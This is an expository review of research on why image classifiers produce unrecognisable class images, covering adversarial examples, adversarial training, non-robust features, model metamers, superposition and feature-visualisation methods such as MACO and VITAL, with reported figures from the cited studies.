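Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered pictures heavily while keeping the network's original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network still labelled all the altered pictures correctly, while a separate recogniser that stood in for human viewers labelled only about 49% correctly. A pilot with five people also suggested that the altered pictures are hard for humans to recognise. Detectors that look for low confidence caught none of these pictures.

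The distinction explains why a classifier has no reason to give low confidence to strange images, but learning p(image) doesn't automatically give a model that reason. Nguyen and colleagues could not test a generative model on ImageNet, because the generative models of the time did not scale to it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on digits, and small deliberate changes to the images still gave it an error rate of 97.5%. Hein and colleagues also cite reports of generative models that assign high likelihood to images unlike anything they were trained on.

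### Many small changes, and the link to adversarial examples

The size of the class regions explains why fooling images exist, and the sheer number of values in an image helps explain why they are so easy to reach.

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of these inputs and that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The score rises by

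150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

If all 1,000 classes started with equal scores and only this one's changes, its probability rises from 0.1% to more than 99.9%. If each input instead went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.04. This is why a tiny calculated change can mislead a classifier even though a little camera noise does not.

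The general form of this sum comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it to explain adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In one well-known case, a photograph of a lion that looks unchanged to people gets the label "library". To aim at a chosen class c, one can start from a photograph x and take a single step:

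x′ = x + ε · sign(∇S_c(x))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by the same small amount ε. An adversarial example looks like its original because it starts from that image and can change only slightly. The search for a class image follows the same gradient, ∇S_c, but it starts from a blank or noisy image, takes many steps, and doesn't have to stay close to any photograph.

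Goodfellow and colleagues showed how close the two are by taking a step of this kind from random noise. On CIFAR-10, a single step made the classifier assign the image to the chosen class with at least 50% confidence 75.3% of the time on average. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only about a quarter of the time for airplanes.

The sum of 15 is exact only for a weighted sum, which a deep network is not. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to weighted sums near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found contradicting evidence: the network's response bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic is best taken as an explanation of how tiny changes can add up in principle, not as an estimate for a real network. A single step along the gradient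 often succeeds, which is separate evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption being exactly right.

### Artefacts or fragments of real evidence?

These images can be read as artefacts of the search. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the evolved patterns got their rich geometric structure from the search procedure, and that this structure had no special ability to cause errors, since noise with one small adjustment also fooled their networks. The three searches of Nguyen and colleagues partly support this view, because one produced static, another regular patterns and the third blurry shapes, all with the same network.

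The formulas explain the style of the patterns much better than their content. They favour symmetry and repetition for every class, so the differences between classes, such as red stitches for baseballs and grids for remote controls, must come from the network, just as the arms in the dumbbell images did. Another network of the same design usually gives the images the same labels, which is further evidence that the patterns reflect more than the quirks of a single network.

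Both sides have used experiments with people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns, each with the network's label and a label from a different image in the set, and asked them to guess which one the network had chosen. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that people had mainly been ruling out implausible labels. For ten of the images, the researchers chose alternative labels for objects that share some visible property with the picture. For example, they paired an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, barely above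 the 25% expected from guessing. The network had labelled these images with more than 99% confidence, choosing from all 1,000 classes.

People can see the stitches and buttons, but in most of these patterns those details don't tell them which class is meant. Someone who already knows the label can find something that fits it, which makes the fragments look clearer than they are. When Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make images that look like static, people matched them to labels no better than chance overall, and matched no single image to its label significantly more often than chance.

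The static can still be meaningful to the network, and even representative of what it learned. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. The signs of such a classifier's weights exactly determine the most effective small change to an image, so that change accurately shows what the classifier uses. The researchers noted that people would not readily see the change's connection to 3s and 7s. Yet adding it to the digits at a strength of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

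The evidence a classifier uses in real photographs can also be unrecognisable to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used trained networks to select the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that best supported the predicted class, and blacked out the rest. Four people shown such reduced images named the right class only 19.2% of the time. New networks trained only on reduced images classified reduced test images with 92% to 95% accuracy, about as well as ordinary networks classify whole pictures.

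Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the data. They may well be right, but the choice of pixels could also have encoded the label. A trained network chose which pixels to keep based on its own prediction, so a new network could learn to infer the label from that choice. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's remnants to a second network trained on whole pictures, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25% and 30%.

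The evidence favours the fragment interpretation for the evolved patterns, although their style comes from the search method. People's inability to recognise anything in the static doesn't settle the question there, because an image that accurately shows what the classifier responds to can be just as unrecognisable. The classifier's confidence doesn't help in either case, since recognisable and unrecognisable images can both reach 99%.

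### Four times the response to a face

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) separates the content of an optimised image from its strength. The study applies activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a model that takes the internal responses of a video network and estimates what a brain scan would show at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. One region the model covers is the fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces than to other objects.

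They searched for a still image that would raise the predicted response of one region as far as possible above the average for the rest of the cortex. This is the same idea as maximising the difference between two class scores, and the reason is similar. Images that maximised the target region's response alone tended to drive many regions at once. A mild penalty limited fine texture. They used no image generator, because one trained on faces could have produced a face regardless of what the region responded to.

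All five searches for the face area produced facial features, such as eyes, noses and the outline of a jaw. The same settings produced small oriented edges for an early visual region and streaks resembling motion blur for a region that responds to movement. Nobody had put faces or streaks into the search, so this is good evidence that the content came from the model.

The strength of the response is another matter.

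| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimised image | +0.339 |

The optimised image produced about four times the response that the photograph did, although it looks much less like a face. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, so the exact ratio means little. They also didn't show the images to anyone in a scanner, so the result applies to the model and not the brain. Still, it is what one would expect if the search collects facial fragments and adds whatever else raises the response.

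When the search could adjust three colour channels instead of one shade of grey, the response barely changed, at +0.343, but the search added a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think the texture contributed part of the response, so they consider the grey image more faithful. This is plausible, but they judged it by looking at the images and didn't measure the response to the texture alone.

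The image with the strongest response was also not clearly the most face-like. They therefore recommend running the search several times and choosing a representative image by eye. This avoids showing an extreme result only because it scored highest, but it also lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice. In their own overview of the results, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the method had ever produced.

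## Class images from classifiers trained to resist small changes

The static and repeated fragments in many class images could come from the search or from the network. One way to tell which is to keep the search the same and change the network's training. In 2019, a group at MIT ran very simple searches on robust classifiers and produced images of recognisable objects.

### Training on the worst small change

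Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training photographs. The loss L_θ(x, y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y for the photograph x. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each photograph within a small distance:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training photographs, δ is a change to the pixels, and ‖δ‖ is its size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The number ε limits that size. The MIT group took this procedure from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

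In one training step, the program takes a batch of photographs and holds the weights fixed. It moves each photograph a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls it back if it has gone beyond the limit. After seven such moves, it adjusts the weights so that the network is more likely to give the altered photographs their original labels. It then repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights.

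For ImageNet, the group set ε to 3, with colour values running from 0 to 1. If a change of this size is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, each value moves by about 0.008, or two of 256 brightness levels.

Suppose, as an invented example, that pictures of classes A and B differ in two ways. One bold input is +1 for A and −1 for B, but has the wrong sign in 5% of pictures. Another 10,000 faint inputs average +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the faint inputs averages 300 for A, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely mostly on the faint inputs.

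If an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.06, the average sum for A falls from 300 to −300, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. (A limit on each input is a common alternative to a limit on the total.) The bold input only drops from 1 to 0.94, so it still indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Adversarial training therefore favours the bold input, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost five percentage points. The class image changes from a faint pattern spread over 10,000 inputs to a single bright spot.

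*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a fairly simple setting. It argues that the trade-off arises because robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, and that these features tend to match human perception better.

### The same search on two networks

The most direct comparison is in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), which used two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Each search maximised the activation of a single unit in the second-to-last layer instead of a class score. It started from a random photograph or from noise and took 200 steps, with no penalty for unnatural images.

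With the standard network, the result often resembled the starting picture or contained abstract, hard-to-recognise patterns. Recognisable objects and textures appeared with the robust network, and a given unit produced the same kind of content from different starting pictures. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that content, so it wasn't just a product of the search.

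In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. With the standard network, the altered picture still looked nearly identical to the first photograph, but with the robust network it looked like the second, even when the second showed a kind of object not in the training data.

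The same search produced recognisable content on a different network, so the search alone doesn't explain the static. Other kinds of training can have the same effect as adversarial training. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), searches on 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does, can also produce convincing images.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to whole classes in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To produce varied pictures, they drew each starting image from a bell-curve distribution fitted to the photographs of the class. They adjusted the image over 60 steps to raise the probability of the class, keeping it within a distance of 40 from its start for ImageNet and 30 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet limit is more than 13 times the one used in training, so the changes go far beyond those the network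 had learned to resist.

The randomly chosen results that Santurkar and colleagues show contain recognisable animals and objects. This is partly because the starting images already have the typical colours and rough layout of the class. But when the researchers started from photographs of other classes, the results still came to resemble the target class.

They compared their ImageNet pictures with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, using two automatic measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a network's internal responses to generated and real pictures, and a lower value means a closer match.

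| Pictures | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | not given |

The robust classifier does better on the first measure, and BigGAN does much better on the second. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often mislead other networks too, so they are likely to get the confident labels that raise the Inception Score. The FID is therefore more informative here, and it suggests that the class images are still quite far from real photographs. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN also had the higher Inception Score, 9.22 against 7.5 for the robust classifier.

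Adversarial training does not remove mistaken associations. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras despite small, bounded changes to each colour value. When they altered photographs of zebras to raise the "horse" score, the zebras did not turn into plausible horses, and the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. A blue sky is a large, visible feature that small changes can't erase, so adversarial training does not discourage the network from using it.

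### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation for why the two kinds of network differ so much. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

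A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. In the invented example, the bold input is robust and the sum of the faint inputs is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs contain many useful non-robust features, and that classifiers learn them during standard training.

In the paper's key experiment, a new network was trained only on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and then given the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. The new network was then tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

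| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either test. The nearly invisible changes must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats, and the new networks must have learned it.

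Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh's finding that some visible evidence for the new label leaks into the pictures with random labels and can account for a little of the accuracy. The version with fixed labels is a stricter test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call real dogs cats, which lowers its score. An accuracy of 43.7% on this test is strong evidence that the invisible patterns are useful.

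They also did the reverse, building pictures that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. To make a new version of each training picture, they started with an unrelated photograph and changed it until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to the training picture. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When they used a standard network to build the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

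A class image that looks like noise may therefore be accurate, as with the linear classifier for 3s and 7s. A clear image from a robust network shows what remains after training has discouraged non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on non-robust features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images and notes that such features generally look like noise when isolated.

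### Objections to reading the noise as evidence

The noise in a class image may not consist of useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. A person can't tell a bug from a useful pattern by looking at the noise. Testing the pattern on other networks, or training a new network on it, gives much better evidence.

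Papers also disagree about how alien the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the noise may be made of familiar details too small or faint to identify. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in a broader sense. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that the features help only in training with labels, not in other kinds of learning. That limits what they reveal about pictures in general, but the objection is weaker here because class images come from classifiers trained with labels.

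*Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test photographs that robust networks classify more accurately than standard ones do. It attributes this to non-robust features, which can be useful on average but indicate the wrong class in these photographs.

A more technical problem is that a class image made from raw scores can change while the classifier's predictions stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or loss. In the two-pixel classifier from the first section, class A had weights (3, 1) and class B had (3, 0). Subtracting three times the first pixel from both scores leaves weights of (0, 1) and (0, 0). The difference between the scores stays the same, so every probability does too. But the image that maximises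 A's raw score, under the same penalty as before, changes from (3, 1) to (0, 1).

Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for every picture and still have different class images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* describes the gradients of robust classifiers as resistant to such manipulation. This can't be entirely right for raw scores, because the adversarial loss also depends only on the probabilities, so the same subtraction leaves it unchanged. Maximising the probability or its logarithm, as Santurkar and colleagues did, avoids this particular ambiguity.

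### Whether a robust network can stand in for a standard one

The clearer images from a robust copy of a standard classifier may be a poor guide to the original, because the two models can differ considerably. Engstrom and colleagues report accuracy figures that show this difference.

| ImageNet classifier | Ordinary photographs | After an attack of size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
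| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The robust classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate. Robust classifiers give different answers from the standard classifier on many photographs, so they must process those photographs differently.

Milder adversarial training reduces accuracy less. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a small ε to obtain a "quasi-robust" classifier that keeps a high accuracy, and its gradients still have visible structure. But two networks can be equally accurate and still use different features. In the invented example, this would happen if the bold input were right 99.9% of the time.

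A robust network's class images can still suggest features to look for in a standard network, such as the bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found for "hummingbird". Standard classifiers also mistook bird feeders for hummingbirds, so the two kinds of network evidently share some visible features. But searching a robust network cannot reveal features that only the standard network uses, and each feature it suggests still needs to be tested on the standard network.

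### What people recognised

The MIT group judged its images mostly by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured recognition with controlled experiments. A model metamer is an artificial input that a network responds to almost exactly as it does to a natural one. To make one, they recorded how one stage of a network responded to a photograph, then started from noise and changed it until that stage responded the same way. All later stages then match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

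People saw each metamer briefly and chose one of 16 categories, such as an animal or a vehicle. They usually recognised metamers made from early stages, which stay close to the original photograph. With metamers from the final stages of standard networks, they did little better than guessing. The same happened with networks trained on larger datasets, trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture.

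The network responds to a metamer as it does to an ordinary photograph, so its scores aren't extreme, but the metamer can still look like noise. Extreme scores therefore can't fully explain why class images look strange.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in all five robust vision networks that Feather and colleagues first tested. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help, so the benefit depends on choosing the changes that most disrupt the network. Adding a smoothness penalty when searching for a standard network's metamers helped, but less than adversarial training did.

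People still failed to recognise many metamers from the late stages of robust networks. Their scores also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because people choosing among 16 categories can often pick the right one for a badly distorted picture. Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

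One modified version of AlexNet filters out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and another begins with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first one's metamers much more often.

Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network, but did better with those of robust networks. This seems to conflict with the idea that the noise consists mainly of useful patterns, because networks trained on the same photographs should share those patterns. Both results can be true, because Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to photographs, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise, where a search has far more room to exploit the quirks of one network. Class images made from noise are more like metamers in this respect, so much of their static is probably specific to the network.

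Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class can vary in most of the possible independent directions. They started many searches from random noise, stopped each one when the network was 90% confident of the chosen class, and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20.

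Much of this variation probably comes from the starting noise, since the searches stopped as soon as they reached 90%. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that a single step from noise is often enough to reach a chosen class. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer directions of variation. Even the most robust networks had far more than real photographs do, and their images began to look right to people only for the classes with the fewest directions.

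### Many features in few units

Recent work on the internals of networks has identified superposition as a possible reason why small changes have such large effects. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across the units and letting the patterns overlap. Most photographs contain only a few of these features, so the overlaps do little harm.

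An optimiser can exploit small overlaps between the patterns a network uses for different features. Suppose the pattern for "whiskers" overlaps slightly with those of 200 other features, so that each adds 5% of its own strength to the network's reading for whiskers. Raising all 200 by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as real whiskers at full strength. The resulting picture would show faint traces of 200 unrelated things.

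Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

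They then studied ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They could not count the features in these networks directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's responses from a small number of recurring patterns. The autoencoders worked better on robust networks, which suggests that features overlap less in them. In the last of the four main blocks, a strong attack raised the average number of active patterns from 126 to 351. This is what the account predicts, but they could not change the superposition in these classifiers and observe the effect on robustness, so the causal evidence comes only from the small networks.

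If superposition is the main cause, a noisy class image can accurately show what raises the score but give little information about the label, because some of its contents would raise the score only by sharing units with features of the class. Gorton and Lewis argue that their account also fits the relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues, because the overlapping patterns in an attack belong to features that are useful in their own right.

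Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the overlaps between classes. In a small artificial network with enough room to keep all the classes separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the information about its ten classes through a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between classes in this layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target.

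The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two units in the layer, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The strong result therefore comes from a rather artificial network, which was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the wider one. Stevinson and colleagues found similar effects without a narrow layer when they used strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With the weakest penalty they tried, the correlation was 0.14. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. Their results cover only overlaps between classes, so overlaps between features in earlier layers could still matter in ordinary networks.

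Networks trained from different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, so the overlaps were not random. For example, "cat" was relatively close to "dog". Some of the content in a class image that looks unrelated may therefore reflect real resemblances between classes.

But robust networks don't always have less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in networks before and after adversarial training, using digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. The number fell when the task was hard or the network was small, but it could rise when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, even as robustness improved. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that small artificial networks drop more features under adversarial training than under standard training.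 This agrees with Gorton and Lewis, but it comes from the same kind of constrained network. Clearer images from a robust classifier therefore aren't enough to show that it has fewer features or has stopped packing them together.

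## Making class images look natural, and what that adds

Adversarial training makes class images clearer by changing the classifier, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to study a standard classifier. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and build an image prior into the search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several priors on the same networks, using each method to make three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

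The VITAL paper's own method, also called VITAL, gave by far the most recognisable images. But it takes its targets from photographs of the class, so some of what people recognise may come from the photographs and not the classifier.

### How each method restricts the search

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad to fine, and the Fourier transform calculates which waves it contains. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which sets where they lie. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, but fine waves dominate class images made without a prior, where people see them as static. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) traces part of the static to layers that skip over pixels as they shrink the image, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

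Blurring the image after each step suppresses the static, but it also removes real edges. Olah and colleagues instead had the optimiser adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to the image, and made the broad waves easier to change. Suppose a wave's strength is x = wz, where the optimiser adjusts z and w is fixed. The gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to x, and any change in z is multiplied by w to give the change in x. A plain gradient step therefore changes x by w² times as much as it would if the optimiser adjusted x directly. If w is ten times larger for a broad wave than for a fine one, the broad wave changes 100 times as fast for the same gradient with respect to x. The highest-scoring images remain the same, but the search is more likely to end at an image with broad shapes.

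They also randomly shifted, rotated or rescaled the picture before each step, so the search maximised the average score over many slightly different versions. A pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's grid scores badly on most of them.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach fails on newer, deeper networks. They measured the waves in class images made from a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The fine waves were far stronger than in ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural photographs and searches only for the phases:

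maximise, over φ, the average of S_c(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) over random changes τ

Here r lists the fixed magnitudes, φ lists the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The optimiser can shift each wave but cannot make it stronger. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall magnitude of the input in 2009, and MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave separately. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

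*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced DeepInversion, which creates pictures for training a small network to imitate a large one when the original photographs are unavailable. It relies on the batch normalisation layers found in most convolutional networks (those that apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image). Each of these layers stores the mean and variance of each detector's responses to the training photographs. DeepInversion looks for pictures that the large network assigns to the chosen class and that produce responses whose means and variances match the stored ones in every such layer.

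The stored values cover all classes together, so a single picture of an ostrich won't necessarily match them, but a batch of pictures can match them jointly. This probably explains why batch size matters so much. When Görgün and colleagues made 64 pictures at a time, CLIP recognised 29.9% of them, compared with 4.7% when they made one at a time.

VITAL replaces the stored averages with the network's responses to 50 photographs of the class. It sorts these responses by strength before comparing them. Suppose a detector responds to ostrich heads, and we look at just four positions in each picture.

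1. One photograph gives the responses 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 1.1.
2. Sorted from weakest to strongest, these become (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.1), with averages of (0, 0.05, 0.2, 1.0).
3. The artificial picture currently shows three heads, with responses 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.
4. Its weakest response gets the lowest target, its second weakest the next, and so on. The targets in their original positions are therefore 0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.05.
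5. The optimiser reduces the squared differences between responses and targets, which strengthens one head and removes the other two.

This counters the repeated fragments of earlier class images. But sorting also discards where each response occurred, so the targets contain little information about how an object's parts fit together. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL has difficulty with complex arrangements, such as an ambulance, and can lose local structure, as in its picture of a Persian cat.

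VITAL minimises the differences between responses and targets, plus two mild penalties on noise and large pixel values, whereas the other methods maximise the class score. Its results are therefore class images only in a loose sense.

### The comparison on ResNet-50

Görgün and colleagues tested each image by running it through the network it came from and by using CLIP to match it to one of the 1,000 class names. The search did not use CLIP, so CLIP's results are an independent measure of how recognisable the images are.

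| Images made from ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 gave the intended class | CLIP gave the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs | not given | 69.1% |

ResNet-50 had classified all the photographs in the last row correctly, so VITAL comes close to a fairly demanding standard. ResNet-50 assigned DeepInversion's images to the intended class every time, but CLIP did so less than a third of the time. DeepInversion's images were even closer to real photographs than VITAL's when distance was measured using ResNet-50's own features (35.8 against 58.8). An image can thus be very close to photographs in a network's own features and still be hard to recognise, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers.

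ResNet-50 misclassified most of the Fourier and MACO images, which is surprising because both searches had maximised its score for the intended class. For example, it gave the MACO image for "Maltese dog" a score of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images. Another possible reason is that the MACO search gave the network random crops covering about a quarter of the picture, while the test gave it the whole picture, in which the same fragments look smaller and more numerous.

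The settings matter. ResNet-50 recognised only 2.1% of MACO images when they were 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, although Görgün and colleagues themselves found the larger images easier to read. In tests by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers gave the intended class to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from another version of ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of images from the Fourier search. MACO beat the Fourier search in both studies, but the low percentages in the table may partly reflect how Görgün and colleagues ran it.

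### Transformers, and what people recognised

DeepInversion doesn't work on vision transformers because they lack the batch-normalisation layers it needs. Görgün and colleagues compared the remaining methods on two large transformers, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, which divide the picture into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively. They also tested Plug-In Inversion, which relies on random changes to the picture and uses no photographs of the class.

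| Method | ViT-L-16: network / CLIP | ViT-L-32: network / CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 25.3% / 1.7% | 17.0% / 10.3% |
| MACO | 44.3% / 3.9% | 24.9% / 17.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% / 15.7% | 100% / 38.5% |
| VITAL | 99.8% / 68.2% | 89.6% / 56.0% |
| Photographs | – / 64.8% | – / 65.8% |

For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised the VITAL images more often than real photographs. Real photographs include odd angles and crowded scenes, whereas VITAL aims at an average of 50 photographs, which removes most of these oddities. The higher recognition rate therefore doesn't make the VITAL images better pictures of the class. VITAL still failed on some classes with ViT-L-32, including "scorpion" and "water snake".

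In a study with 58 volunteers, Görgün and colleagues first showed people a class name and asked them to rate how well each image matched it. VITAL received far more high ratings than DeepInversion or MACO. Because the name gives away what the image is meant to show, in another task people described each image in their own words without knowing the class. A text model then measured how close the descriptions were to the correct label, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods, and its 5th-percentile score was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

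The naming task is good evidence that people can tell what VITAL images show, though each person named only nine. VITAL's advantage was much smaller in a second study, where 42 people used the images to predict how covering parts of a photograph would affect a unit's response. For class scores, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier search. This test covered only four classes and was so easy that it could hardly separate the better methods. Görgün and colleagues also report no result for people who saw no class images, so it's unclear how much any of the images helped.

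### How much of a VITAL image comes from the classifier

VITAL matches features only up to the last block of the network, before the weights that turn features into class scores. If you swapped those weights between "ostrich" and "bell pepper", the network would label ostriches as bell peppers, but VITAL would still produce the same picture of an ostrich, because neither the photographs nor the matched features would have changed. A VITAL image therefore shows which properties of ostrich photographs the network's features preserve, but not which of them the network uses to identify an ostrich.

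This matters for finding mistaken associations. If the network has features that respond to the fingers in photographs of a "band aid", the VITAL image will tend to include fingers, even if the final weights on those features are zero. A VITAL image is therefore more reliable evidence of what appears with the label in photographs than of what raises the score, while the reverse is true of an ordinary class image.

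Görgün and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the photographs by adding pictures of other things to the targets.

| Pictures from outside the class | ResNet-50 gave the intended class | CLIP gave the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

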